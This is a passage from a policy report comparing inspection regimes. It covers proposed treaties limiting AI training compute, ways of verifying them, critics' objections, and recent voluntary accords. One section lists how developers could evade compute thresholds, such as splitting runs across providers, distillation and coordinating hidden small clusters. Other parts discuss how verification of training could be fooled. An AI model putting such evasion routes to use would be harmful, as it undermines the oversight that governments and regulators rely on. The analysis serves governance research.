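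The United States has accepted limits of this kind before. After the New York Times revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was collecting European bank-transfer data, European governments won oversight of its requests. The United States also stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to do so. The 2007 decision is much more reassuring than a promise, because a later president cannot use a feature that the satellites lack. Cloud services have no such easy solution, because providers must be able to close the accounts of criminals and customers who do not pay.

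A formal treaty would make a broken promise more embarrassing and might give the other side access to a court, but it would not stop a determined government. Iran used a 1950s treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States to challenge American sanctions. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to exempt medicine, food and goods needed for safe civil aviation, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

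## AI data centres: proposed inspection treaties and the agreements signed so far

Cloud companies own many of the data centres where developers train large AI models. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on AI training could start by counting chips, but they would have little to count under a treaty on when a provider may withdraw its service. Researchers have drafted treaties on AI training in some detail, though no government has adopted one. The AI agreements that governments and companies have signed so far involve no international inspectors.

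### Why the proposals count compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the compute used to train AI models. Training is the process in which a model's billions of internal numbers are adjusted to fit its data. The drafters would rather directly limit the abilities that worry them, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Compute is a rough guide to ability because for years developers have improved their models largely by using more of it.

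Compute is also easier to control than data or ideas. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a large training run needs a building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and governments can deny a buyer the chips. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list.

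The compute in a training run is a simple product:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

Nvidia's H100, the chip that most proposals use as their unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a developer might use 40 percent of their capacity. At that rate, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds). That is roughly half the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

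The table applies the same assumptions to clusters of different sizes.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A treaty that limited only the largest runs could therefore exempt small owners. It would also cover mostly sites that are hard to hide. The chips in a 10,000-chip cluster draw about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of that size, are unsure whether they could find 1,000-chip clusters, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

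Two governments have written compute thresholds into their rules. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures supplied by the companies, and Ansari notes that neither government set up an independent technical check.

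### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and at first be the only members of its executive council.

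The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. It also bans adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the treaty. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴. The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which also set limits below what its signatories already had and required them to scrap ships.

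The rules on sites start at a much smaller scale. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility declared to the treaty's technical secretariat. The drafters consider smaller clusters a tolerable risk because training on 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned level, even under their assumptions, which are more favourable than those in the table.

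Suppose a cloud company in Ireland owns 2,000 H100s and Ireland has joined the treaty. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the government must submit a register of the company's chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. The company keeps its chips and its building, but it cannot move any chips without two weeks' notice and the secretariat's approval. A broken chip stays on the register until the secretariat certifies its destruction. The site is monitored continuously through resident inspectors, cameras or power measurements. If the secretariat cannot establish what the chips are doing, they must be switched off.

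Now a customer wants to rent the whole cluster for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about a week. The government must first report the run and give the secretariat access to all the training code and data. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. One inspector representing the United States and another representing China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either can refuse.

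As under the chemical convention, these duties would apply to a company through its government, which promises not to permit forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The drafters cite the 1998 American law that implemented that convention as a precedent. But their treaty would regulate much more of a company's business than the chemical convention does. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of faster AI chips. Employees could report violations despite their confidentiality agreements. Chip factories would also be monitored, and members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

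The provision for challenge inspections has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. A suspected site must open within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agrees unanimously. No single state has that veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft treaty partly compensates by letting both powers run their own verification efforts, with full access to the secretariat's information. A country such as Ireland would have no comparable way to check on either of them.

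The draft's enforcement measures also go far beyond those in existing treaties. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone developing superintelligence, including in countries that never joined. A privately owned data centre could become a military target because of what its customer was training. The draft describes such attacks as a last resort and justifies them as self-defence, but many governments would reject that reading of international law.

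Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this agreement does not exist and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency measures. The draft is most useful for its detail, which shows how much a government would have to control to enforce a complete halt.

### An "IAEA for AI" and a nonproliferation treaty for chips

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, instead wants the largest training runs to continue under safety rules, much as nuclear power stations operate under safeguards. He proposes an agency to set the rules and check compliance, and an agreement to supply advanced chips only to countries that follow the rules.

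National law would come first. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its government, submit a risk assessment and prove that the model would be hard to steal. Over time, regulators might require their approval before the run and again before the model's release. Belfield expects this to affect only five to ten of the biggest companies, perhaps once or twice a year each.

An International AI Agency would then bring the national rules into line. He describes five phases:

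1. Government AI safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share their methods and results.
3. Governments agree on common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies do with what they promised, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Its auditors visit the largest data centres.

Inspectors might only check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment, without looking at the model. Belfield adds that the IAEA needed about 13 years to reach its standard inspection agreement, so he does not expect data-centre inspections soon. Like the IAEA, the proposed agency would also promote the technology by helping poorer countries get access to it.

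The second part, a Secure Chips Agreement, copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on exports, which allows members to ship nuclear material only to places under safeguards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would start with a register of chips, which could rely on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, and chips might later include features that confirm their location or disable them unless permission is renewed.

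This gives governments a practical reason to join, which MIRI's draft offers only to those willing to stop developing stronger models. It also works without every country's consent, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them before breaking the rules would soon fall behind.

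#### The export controls it would build on

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands have since adopted controls on the equipment too. Belfield calls this the beginning of a nonproliferation regime and thinks the agreement he proposes would be fairer than the controls, because a country could regain access by accepting inspection.

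He also expected the controls to last because both American parties supported them, but they have proved less stable. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip limits to most of the world. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved customers in China. If Washington sells chips for commercial or diplomatic reasons, other countries have less incentive to accept inspectors in exchange for them.

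Belfield also acknowledges that chip controls encourage smuggling and encourage excluded countries to build their own chip industries. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divided the world into countries that supply chips and countries that have to ask for them, as many states resent the nuclear treaty's division. He thinks China would probably stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of Chinese espionage. An agency without China might still prevent American allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it could not tell the US government what AI models Chinese companies were training.

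### What inspectors could check now

Counting the chips in a data centre is much easier than finding out what they have been used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared activity. For declared work, a verifier must check that the company trained the model as it said and that the model has the properties the company claimed. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for all the computing at known sites and then look for hidden sites.

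Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a violator would have to defeat all six to avoid detection. Their assessment draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials at working data centres.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a protected record of what each chip ran | Basic features exist; reliable records across a large cluster need research |
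| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate total computing, while a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Facility meters exist; linking their readings to particular work needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Could start soon |
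| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Search for hidden sites and undeclared work | Already possible, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people are available now because they require little new technology. It is unclear how well they would work against a determined government. A secret project might employ only a few loyal staff, and an engineer in an authoritarian country would take an enormous risk by contacting foreign inspectors.

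Ansari reviews 20 hardware-related methods and finds the same general pattern. Physical inspection, power monitoring and analysis of cloud providers' billing records are ready to use. Software can also use signs such as power use and network traffic to tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy. However, researchers measured this in cooperative conditions and have not systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

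Chips could soon help to prove their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second can't be on the other side of the world. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

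A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip to count its operations is much further off. Estimates of the development time range from 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The H100 can already shield a calculation from the computer's owner and certify what software ran, but the version that Ansari examined could not do this across many chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands.

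#### Balancing the books

The sensor method resembles the accounts that nuclear operators keep for uranium and plutonium. If the meters at a 10,000-chip site indicated about 10²⁵ FLOP of computing in a month, and the company had declared jobs totalling 6 × 10²⁴, inspectors would want an explanation because the undeclared 4 × 10²⁴ is four times MIRI's limit for a single run.

The company would save copies of the model at intervals during training so that inspectors could check the declared jobs. They would choose a short stretch of training between two copies and repeat it on a computer that both sides trusted, starting from the earlier copy and using the declared code and data. If the result was close to the later copy, the company's account of that stretch would probably be true.

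As with plutonium accounting at large plants, the method's error grows with the size of the site. If inspectors could estimate a site's computing to within 5 percent, their error at the 10,000-chip site would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month, half of MIRI's limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, the error would be five times the limit, large enough for a company to hide a forbidden run. Belfield's much higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far easier to check.

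Ansari argues that monitoring equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves traces. Nuclear seals work on this principle. A government with a good laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Ansari worries more that someone could build a hidden weakness into every chip at the factory, which a visit to a data centre would probably not reveal.

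### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses this episode to show that governments, not scientists, decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

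Daley examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. Even this would require an inspector to learn about chip numbers, connections, network traffic and the training itself. This information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Daley takes the idea of this tension between transparency and security from Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control.

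He adds that the problem makes itself worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other government is then less certain that the first is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden run from power readings can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. The inspected country must also consider what its rival will be able to learn from the stored data in ten years.

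MIRI's draft would have this problem because it gives the secretariat access to all of a developer's training code and data, and has American and Chinese inspectors check the code before approving a training run. Inspectors are barred from taking storage devices away, but they can remember what they read. American drug companies fought the biological weapons protocol over less intrusive visits than these. Inspectors under Belfield's proposal would learn much less because they would look mainly at monitoring equipment.

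Daley proposes a design rule he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer inspectors need from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to verify what the system collected and kept. Early experiments have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach can work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley also wants independent experts to test possible methods of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. He cites as a precedent the scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Experts working on AI verification would have far less time.

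The argument is convincing about national laboratories and military computing, but it applies less to commercial data centres in countries that already trust one another, where a treaty might sensibly begin. Enrichment companies found a way to let inspectors see the pipes in their plants without seeing the centrifuge rotors. Whether AI companies could do something similar depends on equipment that engineers have yet to build.

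### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the idea of an AI treaty. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China wants a treaty partly because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and a general slowdown would help it catch up. They also believe China wants one because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to.

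They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements. They also doubt that inspectors could detect violations, since the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign without any visible change. They argue that the United States should instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, and move as fast as it can.

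The historical warning should be taken seriously, especially after Biopreparat, but Dodge and Hochberg's objection about inspection mostly concerns how people use a finished model. The treaty designs they oppose would check training, which leaves physical evidence. They say chips, power and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet their own policy depends on governments keeping track of chips.

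Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on enforcement also weakens the case for their alternative, a policy of denial. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over an alleged scheme to mislead suppliers about the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. If customs officers and cloud providers miss such cases now, some organisations will evade a policy of denial too. Dodge and Hochberg want much stricter enforcement, and the chip register and audits in Belfield's plan would provide some of it.

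The two policies also have different time limits. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the chip industry will last five to ten years. After that, denial would no longer work, and the United States would have lost the bargaining power it could have used to get inspectors into Chinese data centres. A treaty would still require China to want one, which the technology cannot bring about.

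### A general technology and a moving threshold

Other critics think the nuclear comparison is wrong. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) made this case soon after OpenAI's leaders and others called for an AI version of the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons. Unlike nuclear technology, AI has uses in nearly every industry. It has no ingredient as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium, since companies can smuggle chips, design better software and eventually build rival factories. And AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The essay recommends working through bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

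Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible software, making one is a physical process. He accepts that his plan would be much less useful if small clusters could produce the most advanced models. His answer is fairly strong for those models but weak for less advanced ones. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy the model, and it cannot be recalled by treaty. The point about gradual value also partly supports Belfield's case, since a country that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive has more to lose from a cut-off than one that needs a single bomb.

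The critics' objection about better software is more damaging because it affects even a well-enforced treaty. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after a little over four years. A model that MIRI's draft banned at the outset would by then need no approval, and 16 chips could train it in under three weeks.

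Developers could also get around a threshold in other ways, several of which Ansari lists:

- They can spend more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers. This improves its results without adding to the training total.
- They can train a large model in private and use its outputs to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit.
- They can adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.
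- They can split a run among several cloud providers. A RAND analysis calculated that the developers of BLOOM, a model from 2022, could in theory have presented their training as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP.

Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need far less communication, and start-ups have used computers on different continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Those models are small by the standards of leading companies. But if 100 hidden clusters of 16 chips could cooperate efficiently, they would take 18 days to reach the level MIRI proposes to ban, while one cluster alone would take five years.

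MIRI proposes restricting research that makes training cheaper or easier to distribute, and letting the secretariat lower the thresholds. This is consistent, but it extends the treaty from a few hundred buildings to the work of thousands of scientists, and inspectors have no good way to check which ideas a researcher is working on. Lower thresholds would also catch universities and small businesses. A less drastic solution is to test what finished models can do and adjust the limits accordingly, but by then the model already exists and someone may have stolen it.

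One part of the 2025 draft is out of date. It would let companies keep running existing models because these did not seem able to do much dangerous AI research themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, so inspectors would now have to worry about how companies use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues themselves say that use is much harder to monitor. Daley concludes that training compute is defensible to monitor in the near term but not permanently. A treaty that needs eight years to install its meters could easily miss the period when they would be useful.

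Another AI Frontiers essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could skip the meters and give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. The auditors would do the work that the hardware is not ready to do, but they would see even more of the companies' secrets.

### What governments and companies have signed

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the European Union, Israel and the United States were among the first to sign. Members must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report on what they have done to a conference of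 the parties, but the convention does not limit compute or provide for international inspectors.

The AI convention is also weakest on companies. Its rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not give its members this choice. The AI convention also excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security, so it does not cover the military computing that most worries rival powers.

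The White House has instead had companies make promises directly to their own government. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the White House was also considering whether to turn the promises into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

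In early December, officials from the president's AI task force met the six companies and gave them until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards are due in January, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they have the standards.

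Outside audits are more than most technology companies have accepted before. They differ from treaty inspections because the companies hire the auditors, whereas a chemical plant has no say in who inspects it. Other governments have no right to see the results. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, have not signed, so the accord covers the developers of many leading models but not all the companies that own the data centres.

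An earlier American effort was even less open. In August 2026 the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, which the White House then declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Unless the framework is published, foreign governments cannot judge whether American companies are following it.

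On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact has no text yet. Even a weak agreement would be useful because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but the group works by consensus and cannot make binding law.

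The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. Their officials held a first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but provided no way to verify compliance. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules to China's advantage.

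More recent contacts have been about commercial grievances. American officials accuse Chinese companies of improving their models by training them on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026 (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is also one way to evade a compute threshold, so negotiators of a treaty on AI training would have to settle the same dispute.

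## What the cases share, and what a treaty on infrastructure operators would need

The eight cases range from working inspectorates to proposals that no government has adopted. The table compares them on the points that matter most for a treaty on infrastructure companies. For drafts and proposals, it shows what the drafters wanted.

| Case | What the rules limit | Whom they legally bind | What inspectors may see | What industry gained or feared | What the home state wanted | Result |
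|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | States, and companies through national law | Declared plants, under managed access | Kept its export trade; feared losing trade secrets | A worldwide ban, with American exceptions on samples and security | About 200 industry inspections a year |
| Nuclear safeguards | The spread of nuclear weapons | States, and companies through licences | Accounts, material and some equipment | Took part in nuclear trade; feared espionage | No new nuclear powers; equal treatment for its own firms | Over 3,000 checks in 2024, but little access in Iran |
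| Biological weapons protocol | Germ weapons | States, and companies through national law | Declared sites, largely as the host chose | Feared stolen microbes and bad publicity | Secrecy for biodefence and a free hand on exports | Rejected in 2001 |
| Wassenaar controls on hacking tools | Exports | Exporters, through national law only | Nothing; officials read licence applications | Feared delays in fixing software flaws | The final say over its own companies' sales | Uneven licensing |
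| Cyber treaty proposals | Attacks by states, or poor security at operators | States | Evidence after an attack; no foreign visits to operators | Hoped for protection from state hacking | Freedom to use its own hackers | Voluntary norms and pledges |
| Radio rules applied to Starlink | Transmitting without the local government's permission | States that register satellites | Nothing at the company; a board reads submissions | Feared the cost of policing terminals | Service for Iranians, despite Iran's objection | A breach found, but no penalty |
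| Cloud cut-offs | Nothing yet; one proposal would limit American orders | Nobody yet | Nothing | Feared losing foreign customers | Full use of its sanctions | Contracts and technical safeguards |
| AI training treaties | Compute, or the safety of large training runs | States, and companies through national law | Chips, and in one draft code and data | Hoped for access to chips; feared theft of models | A lead over rival countries | No treaty; voluntary promises at home |

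Only the chemical and nuclear systems regularly send international inspectors into private plants. In both, inspectors look for a physical substance, and most of the companies they visit do not sell the forbidden weapon. Companies also had a commercial reason to accept the rules, because countries that stayed outside the system would have lost trade. The leading governments wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the weapons and were willing to open at least some of their own industry to inspection in return.

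The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable trade benefit, and the US government did not want it. In most of the digital cases, the home state holds the power that a treaty would limit, such as hacking, imposing sanctions or approving exports. Eight cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially because both superpowers also supported the two inspection systems during negotiations.

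### Access that proves compliance can expose weaknesses

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why rivals keep paying for arms races instead of agreeing to stop. A state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting.

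In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches. An agreement lasts only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, this condition is:

*[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one facing punishment, and *c* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement, which is the most the cheat can lose if the agreement ends.

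Suppose a state's secret effort to break an agreement has a 20 percent chance of success, would gain it 50 units and costs 1, while the agreement saves it 20. The expected gain from cheating is 9 units (0.2 × 50 − 1). The state loses the agreement's savings if its effort succeeds or is detected. If the other state detects 20 percent of unfinished efforts, the expected loss is 7.2 units (20 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)), so cheating is worthwhile. Detection has to reach about 31 percent to deter it. If the state could convert civilian equipment faster, doubling its chance of success to 40 percent, detection would have to reach about 92 percent.

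Spies and satellites may be enough to reach the necessary rate. If they are not, the suspected state has to admit inspectors. The second condition is that the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both conditions. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat.

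Coe and Vaynman use Iraq before the 2003 war as an example. The security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed inspections that could have shown it no longer had the weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can allow for verification while protecting secrets. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories on those terms. The two sides agreed to more limited visits. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

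The theory fits the top rows of the table well. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry the least risk where civilian firms with no security role run the sites, as they do at most chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Biodefence laboratories have a security role, as does a data centre that serves both shoppers and an intelligence agency, so inspecting them should carry more risk.

The model explains less about the other cases. Secrecy was not the reason the ITU's ruling on Starlink failed, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement never tried to inspect one another's software companies. The model assumes that both sides would benefit from restraint and that a side that cheats has something to lose, but neither assumption clearly holds in these cases.

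Coe and Vaynman also treat the cost of inspectors as negligible beside the cost of weapons. That is reasonable for missiles but less so for a treaty on commercial services, since governments have cut chemical inspections when money was short. The secrets in their model matter for their military value, whereas the drug companies mainly worried about competitors.

### When peaceful and military uses look alike

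Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on why some technologies make inspection harder than others. They look at whether a technology is distinguishable, meaning that an observer can easily tell military use from civilian use, and whether it is integrated, meaning that armies and the wider economy use it for many purposes. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also highly integrated, they learn more about other things in the process. Daley has applied these ideas to AI.

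Armour and large guns distinguish warships from civilian ships, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit warships without inspectors, even though ships were widely used. It is hard to tell whether a nuclear plant serves civilian or military purposes, but nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in an enrichment hall learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

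Prospects are worst for technologies that are both integrated and hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe reviewed 24 military technologies and put five in this group for recent decades: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and spacecraft. The only significant agreement they found on any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Spacecraft became another such case in the 1970s, as satellites took on more jobs. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle would never be used that way.

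The chemical industry is an awkward case for this theory because many of its products are dual-use and other industries depend on them. Vaynman and Volpe answer that armies used chemical weapons for only a few tasks, so inspectors learned little of military value, while companies bargained for rules to protect their trade secrets. This is plausible, but it means military integration matters far more than commercial integration. A cloud provider that serves a defence ministry is highly integrated with both military and commercial activities.

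They expect attempts to control military AI to fail because it is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and will soon be in use everywhere. This argument is more convincing for finished models than for training, which is easier to observe. For technologies with both problems, they suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession. Other countries can then recognise a violation, such as cutting off a hospital's computers, by its effects, although only after the harm has begun.

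### An illustrative clause on withdrawing service

The following wording is an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> *A large cloud or satellite operator may not withdraw or restrict service to a hospital, power grid or emergency service in another party's territory without twelve months' notice and a review by an independent panel. It may immediately isolate an account that endangers other users, but must report this within 24 hours. No party may require an operator to do what this clause forbids.*

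Some satellite companies already accept a stricter duty for ships in distress. The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), an intergovernmental body, oversees the companies that carry distress calls and safety warnings at sea. IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025) with the operator Inmarsat requires the company to provide these services "at all times". Inmarsat must give three years' notice to change or discontinue one of the services and five years' notice to end them all. It also needs IMSO's confirmation and the endorsement of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency.

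American companies have joined the system too. Iridium applied to the IMO through the US government, according to SatNews' *Iridium Communications + International Maritime Organization (IMO)* (2014). In April 2019 it signed an agreement that made IMSO the regulator of its distress service, according to Boating Industry Canada's *Historic Public Services Agreement Signed as Iridium Continues Readying GMDSS Services* (2019). The incentive is commercial, because an international convention requires most large ships to carry distress equipment, and a satellite service counts towards this requirement only if the IMO has recognised it.

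#### From declaration to breach

Suppose a Danish hospital keeps its patient records with an American cloud provider on servers in Ireland. The declaration would have to start with the hospital, because the cloud provider may not know whose records it holds. Hospitals often buy records software from a specialist firm that rents its servers from another company. Denmark would need to trace these links and tell the provider which accounts to protect. The provider would then declare the number of protected accounts in each country, its plans for restoring them after a failure, and any suspensions.

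Danish regulators could do most of the checking, with help from their Irish counterparts. Staff from a small treaty secretariat could watch the provider practise moving the hospital's records to a backup site. IMSO's *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026), the model text for new companies, requires similar exercises with IMSO present. Companies must also report planned interruptions at least 24 hours ahead and unforeseen ones within 24 hours.

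The hospital would notice a breach within minutes, but it might not know why the service had stopped. The provider could blame a damaged cable, a cyberattack or an unpaid bill. Investigators would need a record of who changed the account and when, stored so that the provider could not alter it.

A provider could also withdraw gradually, by slowing the connection, ending security updates or tripling the price. A clause requiring a minimum level of availability would cover some of these cases. A standard of 99.9 percent, for example, allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, which a customer can measure. The clause would not cover a refusal to extend satellite coverage to a new area, the issue in the dispute over Crimea.

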